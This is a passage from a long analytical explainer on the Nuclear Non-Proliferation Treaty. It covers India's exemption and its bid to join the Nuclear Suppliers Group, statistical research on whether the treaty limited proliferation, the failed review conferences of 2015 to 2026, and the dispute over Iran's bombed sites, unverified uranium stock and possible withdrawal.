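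The demands for equal treatment came mainly from the other holdouts. Israel proposed in 2007 that the suppliers replace India's special treatment with general criteria, which Israel itself might have met. Pakistan retaliated. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, using the consensus rule of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked body in Geneva where talks would take place. Its diplomats argue that such a treaty would lock in India's larger stocks and that the exemption lets India add to them. Other governments suspect that Pakistan would have found another reason to block the talks, but the Indian deal gave it its best argument. The treaty, which NPT members were promised in 1995, has made no progress.

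### India in 2026

India has still not been admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, ten years after applying. The United States announced in 2010 that it would support Indian membership, and the group discussed the question in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision. India formally applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members first agree on how to treat any applicant outside the NPT. Several smaller countries also wanted general criteria.

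China has its own reasons to keep India, a rival, out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and to protect Pakistan, whose admission India could block forever if it were a member. But its stated argument is the one critics of the exemption made in 2008, that the group should not bend its rules for one favoured country. Between 2016 and 2018, India did join three other export control groups, none of which includes China. They cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological goods.

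American companies have gained little from the deal. An Indian law of 2010 made suppliers as well as operators liable for damage from a reactor accident, and American suppliers stayed away. Westinghouse agreed in 2012 to negotiate over preliminary work on an Indian site, but no American reactor has followed. In January 2025 the American government removed three Indian nuclear organisations from a trade blacklist. In December 2025 India's Parliament replaced the 2010 law with one that opens nuclear power to private companies and relieves suppliers of most of the liability.

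India today buys uranium from several NPT members and still makes fissile material for weapons. Members continue to call for universal membership, but no government is seriously pressing India to join the treaty.

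## 2004 to 2022: Research on whether the treaty worked and whether it was failing

While governments argued over Khan's sales and India's exemption, political scientists tried to measure whether the NPT had worked. In 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published an early statistical study of why states seek nuclear weapons, and other researchers soon added the treaty to such studies as a possible cause of restraint.

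The raw numbers look good for the treaty. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, cite a count of 31 states with the capability to build nuclear weapons. Ten built them, and only four of those (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) did so after the treaty opened for signature. It is much harder to say why the other 21 did not. The treaty, American threats or American protection may have held them back, or they may never have wanted a bomb. The reason affects how much harm an outsider can do, because another country's bomb matters much more to governments that gave up the option trusting others to do the same than to governments that had no use for one.

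### Why a clean record proves little

Governments that don't want nuclear weapons have more reason to join the NPT, because they give up nothing by joining and gain access to nuclear technology and a good reputation. Members would therefore build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect, which statisticians call a selection problem.

Suppose there are 100 states, and the 80 that never want the bomb all join the treaty. The other 20 want it, but ten of them join anyway because an ally insists or they need reactors. Five of the ten that stay out build a bomb. The table compares a treaty that has no effect with one that stops most of the ten reluctant members from building a bomb.

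| | If the treaty does nothing | If the treaty works |
|---|---|---|
| 80 members that never wanted the bomb | 0 build it | 0 build it |
| 10 members that wanted it | 5 build it | 1 builds it |
| 10 outsiders that wanted it | 5 build it | 5 build it |
| Share of all members that build it | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Share of outsiders that build it | 50% | 50% |

Outsiders are nine times as likely as members to build a bomb even if the treaty does nothing. An observer would need to compare the ten reluctant members with the ten outsiders, but can't do so without knowing which members wanted the bomb. If all 20 states that wanted the bomb had stayed out, no member would have built one, and the treaty would have had a perfect record without restraining anybody.

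This is the problem with a fact that the treaty's supporters often cite. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while it was subject to the NPT and its inspections. Supporters also argue that the treaty reduces uncertainty, since each member learns more about what the others are doing. That would make it useful even to governments that don't want nuclear weapons.

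A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes three kinds of member. Some never wanted the bomb. Some were planning to seek it but joined under pressure from allies. Others joined under one government and later came under leaders who regretted it but found that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. Iran roughly fits the last description, since its revolutionary government inherited the Shah's membership in 1979. Every government has a reason to claim it never wanted the bomb, and some that never did come under suspicion anyway.

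The regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America provide some direct evidence of selection. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states eligible to join one. States that were involved in military conflicts or had nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. But states that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, so joining does not always mean that a government feels safe.

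The data are also poor. Governments conceal the start and end dates of their weapons programmes, and so few states have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two cases can change a study's result. Of 13 statistical studies that looked at the treaty, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison

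Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to get around the selection problem, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their unit of analysis is the country-year, so Japan in 1973, before it ratified the treaty, and Japan in 1977, after it had, count as separate observations.

They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, based on its observable characteristics. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were very similar on this estimate and on other variables. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample to see whether members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

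Treaty members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country would pursue them in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

In terms of the example above, Fuhrmann and Lupu were trying to find the ten reluctant members and compare them with similar outsiders. The method works only as far as the variables capture how much a government wanted the bomb. No dataset records a leader's private intentions, and the two scholars acknowledge that their measure is imperfect. Their tests found that a missing factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. CSIS calls their work the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that no statistical method may be able to settle the question, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

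A matched comparison also needs non-members, and hardly any were left by the late 1990s. Most of the useful comparisons therefore have to come from the 1970s and 1980s, when dozens of states were still undecided. Several states that ratified in those years did so under American or Canadian pressure, and the same governments pressed them not to build a bomb. That pressure may account for part of the effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu attribute to membership.

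Their comparison may also understate the treaty's effect. If exporters refused sensitive technology to outsiders because of rules built around the NPT, the treaty restrained some non-members too, and the gap between members and non-members would be smaller than the treaty's full effect. Whether the study overstates or understates that effect, it measures only how membership affected members, so it can't show how one more outsider would affect them.

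### American pressure, alliances and low demand

Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, studied that second question in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014). Other scholars had rejected the domino theory because the long chains of new nuclear states that officials feared never appeared. Miller thinks they went too far. In an extract published in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he writes that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards nuclear weapons after China's test in 1964. Only India built them, and he gives American policy much of the credit for stopping the other three. He calls the theory a "self-defeating prophecy" in his subtitle because American officials feared a chain reaction and worked to prevent it.

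On this account, a new nuclear state does push its rivals towards the bomb, but how many acquire it depends on whether a powerful government intervenes. The argument depends partly on what counts as a domino. Counting finished arsenals gives one after 1964, while counting governments that took steps towards the bomb gives four. The second count, which is Miller's, is the better guide to the danger, but it requires more judgement, because a government may study the nuclear option without intending to build a bomb.

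Nicholas Miller thinks scholars have underrated sanctions. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that the threat of American sanctions, credible since the late 1970s, deterred states from starting programmes, but that sanctions did not stop programmes already under way.

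Judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed creates another selection problem. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015), the slides for a talk, argues that imposed sanctions usually fail because the threat of them has already deterred everyone it could. Suppose ten governments consider a weapons programme, and eight drop the idea because they fear losing American aid. The other two go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions, and neither gives up. Sanctions failed both times they were imposed, although the threat of them deterred eight of the ten governments.

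Miller's argument can be tested, even though it counts both the failures and the absences as support. It predicts that states that depend more on the United States should be less likely to start a programme, and he found a strong correlation between dependence and restraint. The states that went on with programmes later, such as Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, had little American aid or trade to lose. But the most dependent states were often allies under American protection, so the same correlation would appear if protection was the real cause.

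Miller doesn't regard the threat as permanent. Miller (2019) advised American officials to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a state agrees to a deal, since a government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to stop. He also advised them to put the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, even if that meant lifting some sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

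Reviewers of Miller's book challenged two parts of this history. According to ISSF, which published a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and Fuhrmann 2019), Andrew Coe objected that Miller "neglects" the Soviet Union. Jayita Sarkar asked why the Chinese and Indian tests had alarmed American officials so much more than the British and French tests or Israel's arsenal. If their alarm depended on who had the bomb, American policy is less reliable than Miller suggests at keeping one country's bomb from leading others to build their own, because officials may not react to the next country that gets one.

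Coe had already argued for a different explanation with Jane Vaynman in 2015, that the regime worked because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other states from getting the bomb. Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable institution under fire?*, explain that by the détente of the 1970s each rival could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither stood to gain from new nuclear states, even among its own allies. When the United States threatened South Korea and Taiwan over their programmes, the Soviet Union did not offer them help, and it pressed Egypt and Romania to join the treaty.

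If the great powers enforce the treaty together, an outsider is most dangerous when one of them decides to protect it. Russia's shielding of North Korea since 2022 fits this argument. Continued joint enforcement through a period of bitter rivalry would count against it, and there is some evidence of that from the 1980s. Relations between the superpowers in the early 1980s were at their worst in years, yet the Soviet Union still pushed North Korea into the treaty in 1985.

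Bell et al. (2023) treat the treaty largely as one product of American policy. The American methods they list include persuading reluctant governments to join it, using control over civilian nuclear supplies, imposing sanctions, and making deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their arsenals out of sight. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the treaty or the United States deserves the credit for limiting proliferation, because much of the American effort went through the treaty.

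The effect of alliances is harder to separate from that of pressure, since the same government was usually the source of both. Before Japan's parliament debated ratification, President Gerald Ford's administration reaffirmed that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack, and Gibbons and Herzog consider this promise of protection one of the main things that reduced opposition to the treaty. Pressure could also work without a formal alliance. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 but still forced it to stop its weapons work in 1988.

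The simplest explanation is that most states had no use for the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Yet Brazil was secretly working on uranium enrichment in those years. The book also quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. He had decided to seek the bomb two years earlier, so he may just have been asking for them.

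| Explanation for restraint | Best evidence | Awkward cases |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty | Members pursued the bomb far less often than similar non-members | Iraq and Libya cheated as members |
| American pressure | Few programmes began after the late 1970s; South Korea and Taiwan backed down | Pakistan built its bomb while receiving American aid |
| Alliances | Japan ratified after a renewed promise of protection | Britain and France built bombs as American allies; Sweden gave up the option without an alliance |
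| Low demand | Most states able to build a bomb never did | More than 30 states looked into it |

Most of the treaty's 190 members probably never built a bomb because they had neither the means nor a motive. For the few dozen that considered building one, American pressure and protection seem to have mattered most, but the treaty made both easier to apply. It gave the United States a specific commitment to demand, and inspectors could then check whether the government was keeping it.

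### Will the treaty last?

In *Beyond Pessimism* (2015), Liviu Horovitz disagreed with the many scholars who by the 2010s were arguing that the treaty was close to collapse. In Smetana and O'Mahoney's summary, he argues that the regime's solid foundations and its members' strong common interests make its end highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. On this account the outsiders matter little to the treaty's survival, because a country that joined to keep its neighbours from arming still gets that benefit when India or Israel, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, has the bomb.

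If several members withdrew even though their neighbours had kept their promises, that would be strong evidence against Horovitz's argument. So would a decision by Russia or China that the regime no longer served them. He does not seem to have dismissed that risk, because Gibbons and Herzog cite his article when they warn about it.

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, found little evidence for the pessimists' common claim that nuclear and non-nuclear members are drifting apart over disarmament. They analyzed the text of governments' statements at the treaty's review conferences, an approach that avoids judging the treaty by its latest crisis. But diplomats speak cautiously, and a government can lose faith in a treaty well before its speeches change.

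Gibbons and Herzog are less confident than Horovitz. They trace the treaty's success to four supports:

- **Wide membership** helps to expose secret trade and isolates the states outside. An American government report of 1980 pointed out that each new member widens the gap between members and non-members by two.
- **Adaptability** is the ability to repair the rules, as exporters did in the 1970s and inspectors did in the 1990s.
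- **Enforcement** means threatening and punishing states that cheat, which the United States has mostly done.
- **Fairness** is the weakest of the four, because five members keep nuclear weapons that the others have given up.

They worry that the first three depended on one or two dominant powers. They argue that the world has been moving since the late 2000s towards a system with several great powers, which makes agreement harder and lets smaller states play one supplier off against another. The United States usually asks a country that buys its reactors to accept the Additional Protocol, but Russia agreed to build reactors in Egypt and Belarus, neither of which had accepted it. American proposals to tighten the treaty's withdrawal clause failed in 2010, partly because Russia and China did not take them up.

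Gibbons and Herzog treat the outsiders mainly as tests for the great powers. India's nuclear test led to new rules because Washington wanted them and Moscow did not object, but North Korea's exit did not lead to a stronger withdrawal clause.

The main weakness in Gibbons and Herzog's case is the timing. Several of the worst setbacks came when the United States had no rival. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, Khan's network was at its busiest around 2000, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The United States itself initiated the 2008 exemption for India and left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, a decision they attribute to domestic politics. Having one dominant power wasn't enough to prevent these setbacks, though it may still be better than having several that disagree. Their argument would be much weaker if the great powers kept repairing and enforcing the rules together while competing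 over everything else.

Jeffrey Knopf similarly argued in the same 2022 journal issue that the regime had adapted in the past but had recently lost the ability to do so. Smetana and O'Mahoney replied to both articles, arguing that adaptation to recent shocks is under way but may be slow and uneven.

Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argued in articles published in 2021 and 2022 that non-nuclear states should abandon the Non-Proliferation Treaty and rely on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 and bans nuclear weapons for all its members. In 2017, Thomas Doyle had made a moral argument for a mass departure. People who hold this view see the division between recognised nuclear states and outsiders as part of the problem. The newer treaty has no 1967 cutoff, so India and Israel would have the same duty to disarm as the United States and Russia.

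None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty, and the five recognised by the NPT have rejected it. Gibbons and Herzog agree that anger over disarmament is justified, and they consider unfairness the most serious of the four threats. But they want to repair the NPT, and suggest that the nuclear powers attend the ban treaty's meetings as observers. A practical objection to relying on the ban treaty alone is that standard inspection agreements last only as long as a state belongs to the NPT. A country that left the NPT would need a new agreement with the IAEA to keep its inspections, even if it belonged to the ban treaty, which requires inspections.

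Pretorius and Sauer's proposal is also hard to test. No government has left the treaty on their advice, so nobody knows whether withdrawals would push the nuclear powers to disarm or only frighten the neighbours of the states that left.

### Do challenges make the regime stronger?

Smetana and O'Mahoney make the boldest claim about the outsiders, that violations can leave the regime better off. They call the regime "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for systems that improve under stress, as muscles do. A merely resilient regime would survive a violation unchanged. They combine this with an old idea from sociology, that a group which punishes rule-breaking also reminds itself what its rules are.

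They expect members to respond to a violation by condemning or punishing it, agreeing more exactly on what the rule means, drawing a sharper line between members and outsiders, and creating new rules to prevent a repeat. Their two cases are India's 1974 test and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

India's 1974 test made NPT membership more valuable. Before then, they write, a state that joined accepted more restrictions than a state that stayed out. Afterwards the United States and Canada began to reserve nuclear exports for members and for states with all their plants under inspection. Italy, South Korea and Japan had all ratified by 1976, partly to protect their supplies. Gibbons and Herzog add the case of Indonesia, which had shown little interest in the treaty until it wanted power reactors. Its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament in 1978 that ratification would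 open the way to talks on nuclear aid.

Smetana and O'Mahoney also argue that without the test, exporters would have gone on selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. If another country had then exploded a device in the 1980s, more of its rivals would have been able to respond with their own.

India's test drew only weak condemnation, the first of the four reactions. Yugoslavia congratulated India, as did the head of France's atomic energy commission, in a telegram that France later withdrew. Most governments said little, and Kissinger told the State Department not to issue a strong statement. Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and a few others criticised the test openly, which unpleasantly surprised Indian officials. The new rules that followed came more from exporters' worries about their own sales than from general outrage.

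They make their claim testable by saying what would count as failure. A regime has adapted well if it adds new features in pursuit of its original goals or gains members, and badly if it settles for less ambitious goals or loses members. These criteria can be applied to later shocks as well as to the two cases they chose.

| Shock | What members added | What they lost or left undone |
|---|---|---|
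| India's test, 1974 | Export guidelines; more ratifications | The suppliers' group stopped meeting from 1978 to 1991 |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | The Additional Protocol; exports only to states with all plants under inspection | The protocol is voluntary |
| North Korea's exit, 2003 | UN sanctions after its 2006 test | One member; no binding rule on withdrawal |
| Khan's network, exposed 2003–04 | A UN duty to control exports; ship searches | Copies of the designs may still be in circulation |
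| India's exemption, 2008 | Tighter limits on enrichment sales, 2011 | The inspection rule no longer applied to India |

By Smetana and O'Mahoney's own criterion, North Korea's exit counts against their argument because the regime lost a member. India's exemption also counts against it, because suppliers gave up a goal for one country and undid the advantage for members that Smetana and O'Mahoney credit to India's test. They mention both episodes only to point out that neither caused the regime to disintegrate or set off an unstoppable cascade. That is evidence that the regime survived, which is a much lower standard than improvement.

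They leave North Korea and Iran out of their main analysis because the regime is still adapting to them. This is reasonable for historians who want the full story, but it means that a bad result can always be blamed on bad timing. Their choice of cases has the same selection problem as the membership figures. India's test and Iraq's programme are famous partly because of the reforms that followed, so they can't show how often shocks lead to reform.

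It is also hard to know what would have happened without the shock. Exporters were already drawing up common controls when India tested, and much of the growth in membership after 1991 came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and the end of regional conflicts. Smetana and O'Mahoney concede that the regime would probably have survived without these two episodes, and claim only that they improved it.

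A fair test would list every serious violation, set a deadline for repairs of, say, ten years, and compare the number of new rules members adopted in that time with the number they adopted in quiet periods. It would also count the rules they dropped. Nobody seems to have done this for the NPT. Among the five shocks above, the claim fits Iraq best, fits India's test and Khan's network reasonably well, and fails for North Korea's exit and India's exemption.

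Smetana and O'Mahoney acknowledge that frequent violations would leave members no time to recover, and that a violation nobody condemns can encourage others. They also doubt that their claim applies to powerful states at the centre of the regime, because India in the 1970s and Iraq in 1991 were in a poor position to resist new rules. India was no longer in that position by 2008, when the suppliers made an exception for it.

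## 2010 to 2026: Failed review conferences and the war on Iran

In May 2010 the members of the NPT agreed on a final document at their review conference, and they have not agreed on one since. Members normally meet for these conferences in New York every five years and decide by consensus, so a single government can prevent agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel have no vote.

The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without a final document. Those of 1980, 1990 and 2005 had also ended that way, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*. But before 2022 no two in a row had failed. Between the 2022 and 2026 conferences, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and by late 2026 Iranian officials were openly discussing whether to leave the treaty.

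### 2015: A Middle East conference without Israel

The 2010 document had promised a regional conference on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as the 1995 resolution had sought. It was due in 2012 but never took place, because governments in the region could not agree on the terms. In 2015 Egypt lost patience and, with Arab and non-aligned support, proposed that the UN secretary-general call the conference with or without Israel, with no agreed agenda and no discussion of regional security, according to Al Defaiya's *Talks Over Ban of Atomic Weapons in the Middle East Fail* (2015). Russia drafted a last-minute compromise that set a deadline of March 2016.

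The United States had said at the start that every state in the region must agree to the terms. On the last day it rejected the text, as did Britain and Canada. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus*, Rose Gottemoeller, the American under-secretary for arms control, said her government had been ready to accept everything else in the document. Canada wanted Israel included in any negotiations. United Nations University's *Why 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart* quotes the head of the British delegation as saying that "this issue and this issue alone was the stumbling block".

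Britain had a reason to say so, since it was a nuclear-weapon state and the conference had spent most of its four weeks arguing about disarmament. *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2015) reports that the American objection surprised some delegations, which had heard little about the Middle East talks.

Israel's refusal to join the treaty was the main cause of the 2015 failure, though three members blocked agreement. Israel could have ignored an invitation to talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, as it has since. In 2018 Arab governments took their plan for the zone to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, and yearly meetings began in 2019 without Israel or the United States. Moving the dispute there eased some of the pressure on the NPT, and the Middle East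 was not the issue that prevented agreement in 2022.

### 2022: Russia and the Zaporizhzhia power plant

In March 2022 Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. On 26 August Russia blocked the tenth review conference's 35-page draft final document, objecting to two paragraphs about the plant's safety. According to Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, every other member was prepared to accept the text, though most were disappointed by how little it asked of the nuclear powers. She thinks they wanted to shore up the treaty after a decade without an agreed outcome.

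The four outsiders had no part in this. Russia had already broken its Budapest promise to Ukraine in 2014, and the invasion also gave any government thinking of giving up a weapons programme more reason to distrust such promises from a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

### The strikes of June 2025 and February 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was already in dispute when the bombing started. A 2015 agreement with six powers had limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent. Separately, IAEA inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared and had spent years asking it to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not given a credible explanation.

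Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The fighting lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. Israel said Iran was close to building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Both statements could be true, since a government can collect the material for a weapon without having decided to build one.

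A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In early December, talks to end the fighting were stalled, attacks continued intermittently, and the US Navy was blockading Iran.

Israel had bombed a treaty member's inspected reactor once before, at Osirak in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned that attack. This time the Council could not do the same, because the United States was one of the attackers and had a veto. The United States is also one of the treaty's three depositaries, or record-keepers.

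No article of the NPT forbids attacks on nuclear plants. The IAEA's members have declared several times since the 1980s that attacking peaceful nuclear plants violates international law, but those declarations carry no penalty. Iran asked the agency's general conference in September 2026 to consider prohibiting such attacks, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*.

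The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In October 2026 Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. Someone who thinks the regime exists to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons could count the strikes as enforcement. But as a result of them, inspectors lost their knowledge of what Iran had already made.

### 2026: One paragraph about Iran

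The eleventh review conference opened in New York in late April 2026, two months into the second war. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran becoming one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page draft early and gradually cut it to eight pages. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the early version had long passages on Iran's safeguards violations and on the attacks on its nuclear sites. The last version replaced them with one paragraph in brackets, which indicated that the text was unfinished.

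That paragraph ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the statement. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of the condemnation of the attacks, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball (2026) for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

Article II already bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, but only while it is a member of the treaty, and Article X lets members leave. The draft's "never" has no such limit, and the draft applied it to no other country.

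On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward, so no government had to block it in public. The American delegate said that the United States would have accepted the last draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) gives more of the blame to the United States, for demanding the sentence on Iran while keeping out any criticism of its own attacks. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which has long criticised American nuclear policy. Each American demand was understandable alone, but together they would have had the members censure Iran and say nothing about the two countries that bombed it.

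The draft might have failed even without the dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes several other disputes that were close to breaking out. Viet had dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, and this angered South Korea and Japan. He had also dropped the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia and a paragraph on nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries.

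The five nuclear-weapon states had meanwhile removed any commitment to begin disarmament talks, or even to pursue discussions urgently, leaving only a call for "constructive dialogue". American attempts to delete the language supporting the test ban failed because most members defended it.

When the main text failed, the United States proposed adopting only the part on improving future reviews, under which the nuclear-weapon states would have answered questions about their reports. Russia, China and Iran refused. The next conference is in 2031.

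### What a missing document changes

A final document does not amend the treaty, so members' obligations stay the same when a conference fails to agree on one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, made this point on the day the 2026 conference closed. Iran still has to accept inspections, and the five nuclear-weapon states still have to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The IAEA's board can still find a member in breach, as it did again in September 2026. The commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 also stand, although the conference did not adopt the draft that would have reaffirmed them.

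The documents do have some legal use. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means, and a text adopted by consensus can count as one. The members have adopted no such text for sixteen years, so they have not settled any disputed point this way. They have not agreed on whether new arrangements for stationing nuclear weapons with allies are compatible with Articles I and II, or on what members owe a state whose inspected plants are attacked.

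People who study the treaty disagree about how much the failed review conferences matter. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares them to the yearly UN climate summits, which often produce weak results but keep governments talking within one framework. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day in New York, calls this kind of reassurance misguided in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026). He argues that a treaty is strong only while its members continue to accept it and invest in it, and that the third failure leaves the NPT weaker. He also noticed that many of the treaty's usual supporters did not much mind losing the final draft.

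The treaty's history gives the optimists some support. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed, largely over disarmament, and dozens of states joined in the years that followed. But in the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were still enforcing the treaty together. Chatham House notes that they helped the 1985 conference reach consensus even though their arsenals were near their peak and the Osirak raid had taken place only four years earlier. The governments that would have to cooperate in this way now could not agree on a paragraph about North Korea.

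### The uranium that inspectors have lost track of

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material with repeated measurements, cameras and seals, and start each visit from the last confirmed figure. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Its last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

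Enriched to 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Most enrichment work is in the early stages, so a fairly small plant could enrich the stock the rest of the way to weapons grade. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. It can't say how much survived the strikes or whether Iran has moved any.

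On 18 November 2026 Grossi told his board that inspectors had lacked continuous knowledge of the stock for about 18 months. The only plant they could visit was the power reactor at Bushehr. He said the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is the basic finding safeguards exist to make. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo in 2025 on how to inspect bombed sites safely, but Iran now says inspectors can return only after a wider political settlement.

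Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said that the agency probably wanted to see the damaged plants to measure how well American weapons had worked. There is no evidence for that accusation, but a government that expects another attack has an obvious reason not to publish the location of what the first attack missed. Any member in that position would face the same choice. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's programme. Grossi replied that inspectors with legal access provide better information.

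### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. It was based on the breach the board had found in June 2025, before the bombing, and also cited a June 2026 demand that Iran declare its remaining uranium.

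The IAEA's statute says that its board "shall" report a breach, but the board put off doing so three times over more than a year (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026).

Russia and China voted for the only earlier referral of Iran, in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. Both voted against the 2026 referral, and either can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Britain, France and Germany had already restored the old UN sanctions in September 2025 under a clause of the 2015 agreement, but Russia, China and Iran do not accept that those sanctions are in force.

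In 2006 the great powers disagreed over how hard to press Iran but still enforced the rules together. By 2026 that cooperation had broken down. Two permanent members of the Security Council were shielding Iran, a treaty member in breach of its safeguards obligations, and another had bombed it without the Council's approval.

### Tehran's argument about leaving

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT for years, so a threat alone means little. The threats of autumn 2026 were more numerous and came from higher up:

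| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 September | A member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, submitted a bill for withdrawal under the most urgent procedure |
| 29 September | The deputy speaker said parliament would consider withdrawal |
| October | Another member said that ten such bills had signatures |
| 12 November | The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and for considering withdrawal |
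| 23 November | The head of parliament's security committee said it would pass a law quickly once the state decided |
| 23 November | The foreign ministry said that Iran was still a party and had made no decision to leave |
| 5 December | The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not considering withdrawal but was debating its nuclear doctrine |

The report of the Assembly's call deserves some caution because it comes from a Russian tabloid article, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the security committee, said in TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* that the decision to withdraw does not belong to parliament. A more serious sign is that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said Iran might leave the treaty if military operations against it resumed, according to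 Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

The main argument for leaving is that membership did not help Iran. ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026) reports that Araghchi, who does not support withdrawal, relayed this argument at the Doha Forum on 5 December. He said Iranians in the media and universities were arguing that a doctrine of membership and thorough inspections had been of no use to the country. Critics go further and claim that inspectors' findings helped the attackers choose targets. One member of parliament, Abolfazl Zohrevand, says that the strikes have already pushed Iran out and that no announcement is necessary.

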